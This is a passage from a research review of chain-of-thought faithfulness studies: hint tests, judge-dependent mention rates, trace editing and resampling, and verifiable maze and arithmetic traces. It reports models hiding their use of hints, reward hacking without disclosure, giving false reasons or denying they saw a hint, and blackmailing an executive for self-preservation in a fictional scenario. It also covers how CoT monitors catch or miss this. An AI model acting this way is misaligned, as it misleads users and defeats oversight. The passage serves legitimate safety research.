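The researchers first ask a multiple-choice question without a hint and record the answer. They then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. They keep only the cases in which the answer switched to the hinted option, and someone, usually another language model acting as a judge, reads each of those traces and decides whether it mentions the hint. The result is

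mention rate = (switched answers whose trace mentions the hint) / (all answers that switched to the hinted option)

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reproduces four typical hints. The first is the sentence "A Stanford professor really thinks that the answer is C." The second is a block of metadata that lists C as the answer. The third is grading code that accepts any response containing C. The fourth is a message that the model has gained unauthorised access to the system and that the correct answer is C.

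Suppose a model answers 100 questions, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a wrong option. With the hint, it switches to the hinted option on 30 questions, and it mentions the hint in 12 of those 30 traces, so the mention rate is 40%. The other 70 questions don't count because the hint had no influence for the model to mention.

Some of the 30 answers may have switched by chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs. Suppose the researchers rerun the questions without the hint and 3 of the 100 answers switch to the hinted option. Then the hint probably caused only about 27 of the 30 switches. If the model didn't mention the hint in any of the chance switches, the corrected rate is 12/27, or about 44%.

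Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing questions carefully. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training more faithful traces, uses open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. It also uses only wrong hints, on questions the model answers correctly without them, so a new error is more likely to come from the hint.

### Ordinary chat models and reasoning models

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), before reasoning models existed. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In some prompts, the correct answers to the worked examples followed a positional pattern. These features changed the models' answers, but the models' written explanations did not mention them. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness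 is overstated* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist says the result contradicts the simple picture in which the question determines the written reasoning and that reasoning alone determines the answer.

In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) ran the test on three reasoning models and seven ordinary chat models, all of which wrote out their steps. The questions came from MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 academic subjects. The judge counted a mention only if the trace described how the hint changed the answer, not just repeated it. The table gives the mention rates for four kinds of hint.

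| Hint | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside one option, as in the worked examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had already given it | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same base as R1, mentioned the professor 7% of the time. When the user asked "Are you sure?", every model's rate was near zero.

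Reasoning models write traces two to five times as long as those of non-reasoning models, so they might mention hints more often just because they mention more of everything. Chua and Evans checked this by also counting traces that credited a hint when the answer had not changed. The reasoning models still did better overall.

One possible explanation is that developers often train chat models with a reward model that scores the whole response, including the written steps. To test this, Chua and Evans collected pairs of responses that gave the same answer to the same question, one mentioning the hint and one not, and asked GPT-4o to rate them. Excluding ties, GPT-4o preferred the response that didn't mention the hint in 63% to 71% of pairs, depending on which model had written them. An outcome reward, which scores only the final answer, would rate both responses equally. The evidence is indirect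 because GPT-4o was a stand-in for the reward models that companies use, but it fits OpenAI's argument that a model isn't penalized for writing an unflattering reason in an ungraded trace.

A model can also learn to mention hints by imitation. DeepSeek fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on traces from R1, and the resulting model mentioned the professor 48% of the time, while the original Llama almost never did. Instructing chat models to include all relevant factors in their reasoning made no significant difference.

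### Anthropic's study and its training runs

The most cited results come from Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on questions from MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with six types of hint:

- an expert's or user's opinion (sycophancy)
- a claim that the model had chosen this option before (consistency)
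- a visual pattern that marks one option
- metadata that contains an answer
- grading code that reveals which answer will score
- an answer obtained through unauthorised access

According to Young, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

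Chen and colleagues also tested whether outcome-based reinforcement learning makes models mention the hints they use more often. The mention rate rose modestly at first, then levelled off with most hint use still unmentioned. They also studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend, here by using hints that gave away the rewarded answer. Training made the models use these hints more, but the models mentioned them in their reasoning less than 2% of the time, so a monitor that looked only for explicit mentions would have missed nearly all of the reward hacking.

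We would expect this from the formula for the training update, because a rollout that mentions the hint gets no more reward than one that uses the hint without mentioning it.

### Open-weight models in 2026

In *Lie to Me*, Young extended the test to twelve reasoning models with public weights, from nine developers. He used 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA with the same six categories of hint, always pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that they acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these runs. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of the difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but QwQ acknowledged the hint 56.3% of the time and OLMo 81.0%.

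R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues reported. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The higher figures therefore don't show that newer models acknowledge hints more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Within Young's study, however, the newer DeepSeek and Qwen models scored higher than their predecessors.

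Traces acknowledged 79.4% of the influential hints that came from unauthorised access, but only 35.5% of those that appealed to the model's supposed earlier answer. Young suggests that training teaches models to discuss rule-breaking openly. He also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. One possible reason is that only a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working, and the trace has to resolve that conflict. If so, tests that use only wrong hints overstate how often models mention hints in general.

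#### What the trace contains and what the answer leaves out

A reasoning model can mention a hint in its trace and then omit it from the answer the user reads. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took all 10,506 cases from the same experiment in which the model chose the hinted wrong option, and searched the traces and answers separately for words connected with each hint.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits it |
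|---|---|---|
| **Trace mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Trace omits it** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would therefore find a mention of the hint in about a third of the cases, compared with 88% for someone who also read the traces. The share of cases in which only the trace mentioned the hint varied widely between models, at 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned a hint, although 93.0% of its traces did.

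The answer format, rather than concealment, explains much of this gap. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and GPT-OSS-120B usually replied with a single letter, which leaves no room to mention the hint. The keyword search is also crude, because its list includes words like "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear in a trace that never refers to the hint.

Some cases are harder to excuse. On a question about patients with diabetes, R1 gave a medical reason for option B in its trace, but its answer justified the hinted option D with a mechanism that was not in the trace. In another case, GPT-OSS-120B wrote in its trace, "I will not explicitly state 'D is false' in the final reasoning". Young found such examples by reading about sixty cases, which is too few to establish how common they are.

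#### Hints that arrive through tools

Models that act as agents also take in information from emails, files and search results. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the source matters. In one of their scenarios, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model can learn whether its user is liberal or conservative from either the user's message or the output of a tool. The model either reads the preference in a plain summary or has to infer it from raw material, such as the user's browsing history.

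A trace counted as open only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user. On all 15 open-weight models, traces for answers that matched the user's preference recorded such a decision less often when the information came from a tool output than when it came from a user message. They also did so less often when the model had to infer the information. The first gap ranged from 8 percentage points on GLM 5.2 to 77 on OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce undisclosed tailoring when the information came from a tool.

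The absolute rates should be treated with some caution. Answers matched the user's preference in only 43% to 58% of runs, depending on the condition, and because each issue had two sides, some would have matched without any tailoring to report. Still, an agent gets much of its information through tools, so tests that put every hint in the user's message probably overestimate how often it discloses what influenced its answers.

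### The rate depends on who counts

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used three methods to count how often models acknowledged the hint in the same 10,276 traces. A search for set phrases found acknowledgments in 74.4% of the traces. The rate rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models also examined the traces the search had missed. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the answer depended on the hint, gave a rate of 69.7%.

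The disagreement was greatest for hints that apply social pressure:

| Hint | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Grading system | 80.6% | 77.7% |

When the hint was an expert's opinion, the first method accepted 883 traces that Claude rejected, while Claude accepted only two that the first method rejected. A trace might note that a professor prefers D and then argue for D on other grounds. A phrase search counts this as an acknowledgment, but a judge looking for signs that the answer depended on the hint may not. The choice of method also changed the models' ranking, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one count and seventh by the other. Young didn't have people label the traces, so the study can't show which count is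 closer to the truth.

Anthropic's earlier tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a mention rate of 60% when the hint was an expert's opinion and 0% when it was grading code. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the rates for grading-code and metadata hints also depend on how the prompt presents them.

A mention rate is therefore hard to interpret without the exact hints and the judge's instructions. Small differences between models are weak evidence, but large differences under a single judge are more informative. For the professor hint, R1's mention rate was 59% and DeepSeek-V3's was 7%, a gap too wide for a somewhat stricter or looser judge to remove.

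### Simple hints and hard ones

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues that the usual hints are so easy to process that they tell us little about dangerous reasoning. A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing out any reasoning, but it would probably need to write out its reasoning to plan sabotage. The important question is therefore whether models still conceal an influence they can't process without writing.

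METR began by repeating Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got the same results within the margin of error. But it found a flaw in the design, which gave the model hints to the correct answer on questions it had previously got wrong. When METR ran the model twice without any hint, the model got 52 of the 198 GPQA questions wrong the first time and 16 of those, nearly a third, right the second time. The model can therefore switch to the correct answer without using the hint, and it is unfair to fault a trace for not mentioning a hint that the model didn't use. In later work, Anthropic corrected for guessing but assumed that every option was equally likely, whereas a model that has ruled out two of four options will guess correctly half the time.

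METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, and kept those that a model failed in all ten attempts. It then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a software developer's note that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. For each clue, METR measured how reliably the model could work out the answer without a trace. It classed a clue as trivial if the model succeeded at least 99% of the time, and as requiring a trace if the model succeeded at most 1% of the time. The three original Anthropic clues that METR reused were all trivial.

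The result depended on which standard METR applied. Even on hard clues, the models did not reliably say they were using a clue. But METR also applied a looser standard, which a trace could meet by showing every major step in decoding the clue. For example, a model might claim it dreamed that it should multiply 8 by 2 and add 7 to get the answer. The story about the dream is false, but the arithmetic shows how the model got from the clue to the answer. Among 21,272 runs with clues that required a trace, METR found only three that plausibly failed this looser standard.

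METR then gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had really solved the problem. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and 96.2% of those that had not. For trivial clues, the detection rate was still about 99%. A reader can often tell that an answer came from somewhere else, because a trace that fails to solve a problem but still gives the right number looks odd.

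These figures are less reassuring when misbehaviour is rare. If one run in a thousand used a clue, the detector would raise about 38 false alarms for each correct one. The test setup also made detection easier than it might be in practice. Claude usually ignored the clues, so METR had to instruct the models forcefully to use them, and the runs with clues involved harder problems than the runs without. Professional prompt writers spent 119 hours trying to make the models hide their use of clues without defeating the detector, though METR notes that prompting alone may not reveal everything a model can do.

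METR's reply applies to complex influences. METR acknowledges that a simple one, such as a job applicant's sex or race, may leave no sign in the trace. This can happen even on a difficult task, as it did with the patient's sex in the diagnosis experiments by Bürger and colleagues. The two results are compatible, since traces are generally good evidence about plans a model has to work out but poor evidence about simple biases.

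### Silence and false accounts

The mention rate counts every trace that leaves out the hint as the same kind of failure. Zaman and Srivastava object that an incomplete trace need not be unfaithful, and they ran experiments on three small chat models from the Llama and Gemma families. In at least 80% of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning did not mention it. They then sampled each case many times and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 explanations would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, that chance was close to 90% for the Gemma model but below 50% for the two Llama models. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

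This calculation shows only that a model sometimes mentions the hint. If a model mentions a hint in 13% of its traces, the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent attempts is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. But a user normally reads one trace, and the chance that it mentions the hint is still 13%. When the hint was in metadata or was a black square beside an option, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention, and Zaman and Srivastava accept that these omissions look like real unfaithfulness.

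They also found, more persuasively, that part of a hint's effect on the answer passed through the written reasoning even when the text didn't mention the hint. A hint can change which arguments a model writes down, and those arguments can then lead to the answer. In such cases the text helps cause the answer but omits the hint that led the model to write those arguments.

Reasoning that leaves out the hint can also mislead readers if it gives a false reason instead. Chua and Evans asked QwQ-32B-Preview which culture people once called the temple-mound builders. Without a hint, the model correctly chose the Mississippian culture. After a hint that a professor favoured the Hohokam, one response said that the Mississippian culture seemed to fit best but that the professor had chosen otherwise. Another didn't mention the professor and stated that the Hohokam "is associated with the temple-mound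 builders", replacing the real influence with a false claim.

Some traces even deny seeing the hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work on reasoning models in which a model wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and then used the hint. Counting separately the traces that omit the hint, invent other reasons or deny seeing it would be more informative than a single mention rate, because each misleads a reader to a different degree.

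### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for cases where models invent reasons when answering ordinary questions with no hints. They asked models, in separate conversations, whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, so one answer should be yes and the other no. If a model systematically says no to both and gives a plausible argument each time, the arguments can't both explain how it decides.

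Gemini 2.5 Flash often contradicted itself when comparing the locations of a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. The same reasoning should have led it to answer yes when asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, but it answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents. In other pairs of questions, models changed the facts between answers, for instance by giving the same film two different release dates.

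The full test used 4,834 pairs of questions about such things as places, books and films, with ten responses to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The share of correct answers differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions, as when a model gets one right ten times out of ten and the other at most five times.
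- Across all questions of the same type, the model leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5 percentage points.
- The errors went in the direction of that lean.

The highest rate was 13.49% of pairs, for GPT-4o-mini. Reasoning models had much lower rates, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short limit on its trace. Claude did slightly worse with a much longer limit. On some questions, it made up reasons for a yes or a no when, with the short limit, it had declined to answer for lack of information.

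These percentages are not comparable with mention rates, which cover only cases where a hint is known to have changed the answer. This test counts all pairs, including the many that the model can answer correctly. It also detects only one kind of influence, a bias towards answering yes or no. R1's 0.37% here is therefore consistent with its failure to mention most of the hints in Anthropic's study.

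The contradictions might instead arise because the order of the names in a question changes which facts the model recalls, and the model then reasons honestly from those facts. Arcuschin and colleagues have not ruled this out. They think rationalisation is more likely because the changes consistently favour the same answer, and because they could partly detect a bias towards that answer in the model's activations before it began to write. Sampling noise accounts for some of the cases. When they collected many more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified.

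Paired questions can detect only the kinds of bias that researchers thought to test for. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated method that doesn't require researchers to list the biases in advance. It groups a task's inputs, generates candidate factors, and tests in stages which ones shift a model's decisions without appearing as a reason in its traces. The biases it found include one in Claude Sonnet 4's decisions on loan applications.

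## Tests on the text: cutting, editing and checking the steps

In a hint test, researchers change the prompt and then read the trace. They can also change the trace and see whether the answer changes, which can show that a trace matters even when it leaves something out. Zaman and Srivastava, for example, take traces that don't mention an influential hint, replace each trace with three dots, and ask for the answer again. If the answer changes, they count the trace as faithful, though this shows only that the trace affected the answer.

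Researchers use several such interventions, and each leaves some room for interpretation.

| Intervention | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short and force an answer | The model still needed the missing steps | The model could already answer at that point |
| Delete one step | The answer depended on that step | The step was idle, or the question or another step supplied the same information |
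| Insert an error | The error probably misled the model | The model ignored the error or corrected it |
| Insert a foreign thought | Text in the trace can steer the answer | That particular thought had no effect, perhaps because it didn't fit |
| Resample from a chosen point | The text at that point affects where the reasoning leads | The model reaches the same answer by other routes |

None of these outcomes shows that the model uses the words according to their ordinary meaning. The program that writes down its Catalan numbers with 10 added would also give wrong answers if someone altered its notes.

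### The original tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced several of these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They sampled 100 traces per question from a 175-billion-parameter chat model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The traces were about four sentences each, which is very short by current standards.

Lanham and colleagues first cut each trace short after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what was left. The trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. To summarise all the cuts in one number, they plotted the share of answers that already matched the final one against the share of the trace they had kept, and measured the area above the curve. If no cut changes an answer, the area is zero. It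 was 0.44 for AQuA and 0.02 for the easiest science questions. Researchers have since used similar truncation measures to track models during training.

In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the trace to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. One problem says that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, and asks what share of the population own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. After the second model changed 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Across the eight sets of questions, mistakes affected answers most in the sets where cutting the trace had also affected them most.

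Lanham and colleagues also tested two ways a trace could help other than through its stated content. The extra tokens might give the model more computation, so they replaced the trace with strings of dots. This did not improve accuracy. The exact wording might also carry a hidden code, so they had another model paraphrase the beginning of the trace. Accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that the tested model did not rely on such a code.

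Larger models depended on their traces less. On seven of the eight sets of questions, writing out the steps changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, dependence fell as the models grew and as the sums became easier. This may be because a more capable model can more often reach the answer without writing out the steps. Its trace could still be accurate, and Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to see the model's actual reasoning and compare the two.

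### Difficulty and the spread of errors

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied the effect of difficulty on a larger scale. They took problems that a model had answered correctly, altered one step in its reasoning, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. Some edits changed a number or an arithmetic operation. Others inserted a confident wrong answer, ruled out the correct one, or reversed a conclusion.

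The model could then carry on as if the error weren't there, point out the error and correct it, or end with a wrong answer. The table gives the share of wrong answers for three models on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

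Gemma's accuracy without edits was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% on the three sets, so edits led to wrong answers more often on the sets where its accuracy was lower. Because the edits to the mathematics problems differed from those to the others, Jia and Mu ran further comparisons. Numerical edits led to wrong answers in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K but 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems. With wording edits on GSM8K, the rate was still only 6.5%. Within MMLU, where the format and the edits were the same throughout, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in the global facts category.

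Edits that interfere directly with the task also cause more errors. On the harder arithmetic problems, changing the wording led to wrong answers in only 18.6% of cases, 46 percentage points less than changing the numbers.

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model followed the false step, because any disturbance might make it fail a problem that it only just solves. Jia and Mu found that wrong continuations reused more words from the inserted text than continuations that ignored it, which suggests that the error itself often caused the failure. But automatic scoring exaggerated the effect on BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample, two human annotators attributed 24% of outcomes there to the spread of the error, compared with 44% under the original labels. The three benchmarks stayed in the same order, with 15% for MMLU and none for GSM8K.

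The DeepSeek model resisted errors much better than the other two. Jia and Mu credit reinforcement learning, but the model was trained on R1's traces, so it probably learned to check its steps by imitation. Error correction also complicates the test, because when a model corrects a false step, its answer stays the same because it has used the text.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted single sentences from the written reasoning of 16 models on up to six tasks. They call the share of deletions that change the answer its necessity. They also gave the model each sentence alone and counted how often it recovered the original answer, which they call sufficiency. These are some of the results for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and for GSM8K:

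| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Maths: necessity | Maths: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty distinguish three modes. In genuine reasoning, written steps improve accuracy and individual steps matter. In scaffolding, written steps improve accuracy but no individual step matters. In decoration, written steps neither improve accuracy nor matter individually. They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is the strongest predictor of genuine reasoning in their sample.

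The numbers don't support this conclusion well. A review has only two possible labels, so a model that guessed at random would recover its original answer about half the time. o4-mini recovered it in 1.6% of cases, which suggests that the shortened text often left it without a usable answer. Kimi-K2.5's classification as scaffolding on mathematics has a similar problem. It rests on very low accuracy without written steps, but under the same conditions the model also scored 0% on the reviews, where guessing would give about 50%.

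The grouping of models is also doubtful. Basu and Chakraborty list Grok-4 as not trained by reinforcement learning, but they acknowledge that they inferred this from its behaviour and that its developer has not disclosed it. OpenAI hides o4-mini's raw trace, so the sentences Basu and Chakraborty deleted presumably came from its visible reply, which the model wrote after its hidden reasoning.

A low necessity score can also mean that the trace contains the same information twice. For the review "very, very slow", one sentence of the trace might mention the word "slow" and another the critical tone, and either would be enough to reach the answer. Basu and Chakraborty try to rule this out by arguing that with k independent routes to the answer, necessity can be at most 1/k, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes. But under that bound, a necessity of 0.1% allows at most 1,000 routes,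 not at least 1,000, and two are enough to explain it.

Their comparisons within a single model are more useful. They wrote artificial reviews with either one cue or two conflicting ones, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. For three models that had scored low on ordinary reviews, necessity was 3% to 18% with one cue and 28% to 35% with conflicting cues. In a separate experiment, they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary. It wrote more steps, but necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

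### Inserting a thought

Adding a reason to the trace avoids the problem of redundancy, because the researchers know the model would not otherwise have acted on it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, gave three models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, in this case Einstein. The researchers then added an instruction to the thinking section to leave that item out. The reason given was mild in some versions, for instance that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, and extreme in others, for instance that Einstein was human and "I HATE HUMAN".

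Sampling each request 100 times in each condition produced 45,000 generations. The table shows how often the item stayed on the list and how often the model mentioned the inserted reason when the user asked why the item was missing.

| Model | Item on list, no insertion | Item on list, mild / extreme | Reason disclosed, mild / extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% / 26.4% | 35.3% / 5.1% |
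| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% / 8.1% | 70.9% / 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% / 7.8% | 14.2% / 1.0% |

The inserted text clearly affected the lists. In their later replies, the models usually gave another reason, such as wanting a wider range of fields. A reply counted as disclosure only if it repeated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

Hao and colleagues asked the follow-up question after all 30,000 runs with an insertion, including those in which the item was still on the list and there was no omission to explain. If they had counted only the lists without the item, R1's disclosure rate of 35.3% could have been as high as 63%. The disclosure rates also depend on whether the models can see the first trace when they answer the follow-up, and many chat systems delete old traces between turns. Some replies described the inserted instruction, so the models evidently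 had access to it in those runs. Missing text alone would also not easily explain the gap between mild and extreme reasons.

A monitor reading the trace would have found the reason at once, but the model would usually have given a different reason to a user who asked. Young's comparison of traces and answers showed a similar pattern.

### Edited text and the model's own text

A model is unlikely to write on its own that it must leave out Einstein because it hates humans. Edited traces in general contain text the model would not have produced, so its reaction may show how it handles strange input and little about how it normally uses its own reasoning. An edit can therefore understate a step's importance, if the model dismisses the edit as an obvious mistake, or overstate it, if the edit confuses the model.

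Forcing an early answer causes a different distortion. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may always write a decisive calculation late in its trace. If researchers make it answer before then, it gets the answer wrong and every earlier sentence looks unimportant, even though an earlier decision may be why the model does the calculation.

They therefore let the model finish. For each sentence Sᵢ, they run the model 100 times from the point just after it and 100 times from the point just before it. In the second set, the model writes a new sentence Tᵢ in that place. They keep only the runs in which Tᵢ has a different meaning from Sᵢ, as measured by another language model, and compare the final answers:

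importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

Here p(A) is the distribution of answers with the original sentence, and p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) is the distribution with a different one. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. If 70% of runs end in the right answer with the original sentence and 40% with a different one, and all the others end in the same wrong answer, the importance is 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.7) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.3), or about 0.19.

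Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 traces by a distilled R1 model with 14 billion parameters, on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Sentences that carried out calculations seemed to matter most when they forced early answers, but sentences that set out a plan or went back on an earlier step mattered more when they resampled. One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model started with five digits of four bits each, which gives 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. In a case like this, deciding to check the first result can matter more than the arithmetic that follows.

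#### Blackmail and the sentences about survival

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, compared edits with resampling in a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail an executive, Kyle, over an affair, apparently to preserve itself. To discourage the blackmail, they added sentences to the trace that expressed thoughts such as doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some of these sentences themselves and took others from another model or from the same model in a different context. All of them changed the rate of blackmail very little. They then sampled many continuations from the model at the same point and chose ones that expressed the same kind of thought. These had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

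All the continuations began from the same text, so this difference is good evidence that the chosen sentences affected the outcome. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the doubt or the ethical concern, because a sentence the model wrote itself may also contain a specific alternative plan, which a general handwritten warning lacks.

Models also tend to repeat an idea after someone removes it. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace, and counted how many rounds this took. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four rounds in all four models they tested. Removing them hardly changed the decision (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003), while removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

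The model would usually have made the same decision without writing the sentence about survival, though a reader would naturally take that sentence as the motive. Self-preservation may still have had an influence, because the threat to the model was also in the prompt and could have affected the plan directly.

#### How a hint works without a mention

Resampling also helps explain the traces that fail hint tests. Macar and colleagues took 40 MMLU questions on which a professor's opinion made a model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they chose a trace that gave this answer without mentioning the professor. They removed the hint from the prompt, supplied the first few sentences of the trace, and sampled 100 continuations from the model.

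The model gave the hinted answer more often when it was given more of the trace, even though it could no longer see the hint. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for the change. With the hint present, the model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, so it probably reconsidered less. These results support Zaman and Srivastava's finding that some of a hint's effect passes through the text. Each step can look reasonable even when the hint affects which facts the model recalls and when it stops checking.

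Resampling takes a lot of compute. Bogdan and colleagues' traces averaged 144 sentences, so 100 runs from each sentence means more than 14,000 runs for one trace. Resampling also can't test reasoning steps that the model would almost never produce, and it measures a sentence's effect on the answer, which may not match what the sentence says.

### Traces that a computer can check

Ordinary language is ambiguous, so researchers often disagree about whether a step is correct. Some have therefore trained small models on artificial tasks in which a program can check every step.

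Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* gives each square n a score f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the number left. It keeps a list of squares it could explore next and always takes the one with the lowest score. The trace has one line for each time A* adds a square to the list or finishes with one. A program can check a model's trace line by line and reject it if, for example, it enters a wall or finishes with a square that was never on the list.

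Valmeekam and colleagues trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One model found a correct path in 79.9% of new mazes of the type it had trained on, and 97.7% of those paths had a fully valid trace. A model trained on a different type of maze solved 56.2%, with valid traces for 81.1% of its solutions. In a separate experiment with fewer training mazes, the model solved 16.2% of the hardest problems, and only about half of these solutions had valid traces.

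They then gave each training maze the trace of a different maze. A model trained this way never wrote a valid trace, but it solved 83.3% of the first type of maze, slightly more than the model trained on correct traces. A model trained on solutions alone solved 10.0%. On the second type, the model trained on swapped traces solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct traces.

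Further training with GRPO, which rewarded correct paths, did not reliably make the traces more accurate. After GRPO, the model trained on correct traces solved 89.1% of the second type of maze, up from 56.2%, but the share of its solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

#### A different result in arithmetic

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, ran similar experiments on artificial word problems about quantities that depend on one another. In a typical problem, the model is given the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of each organ in a manatee, and must find the number of organs in a marsh. The checking program can check whether each step uses the right quantities. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. A model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time.

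The models had 124 million parameters. They were trained on problems of up to 15 operations and tested on problems of up to 23. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | Exactly 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
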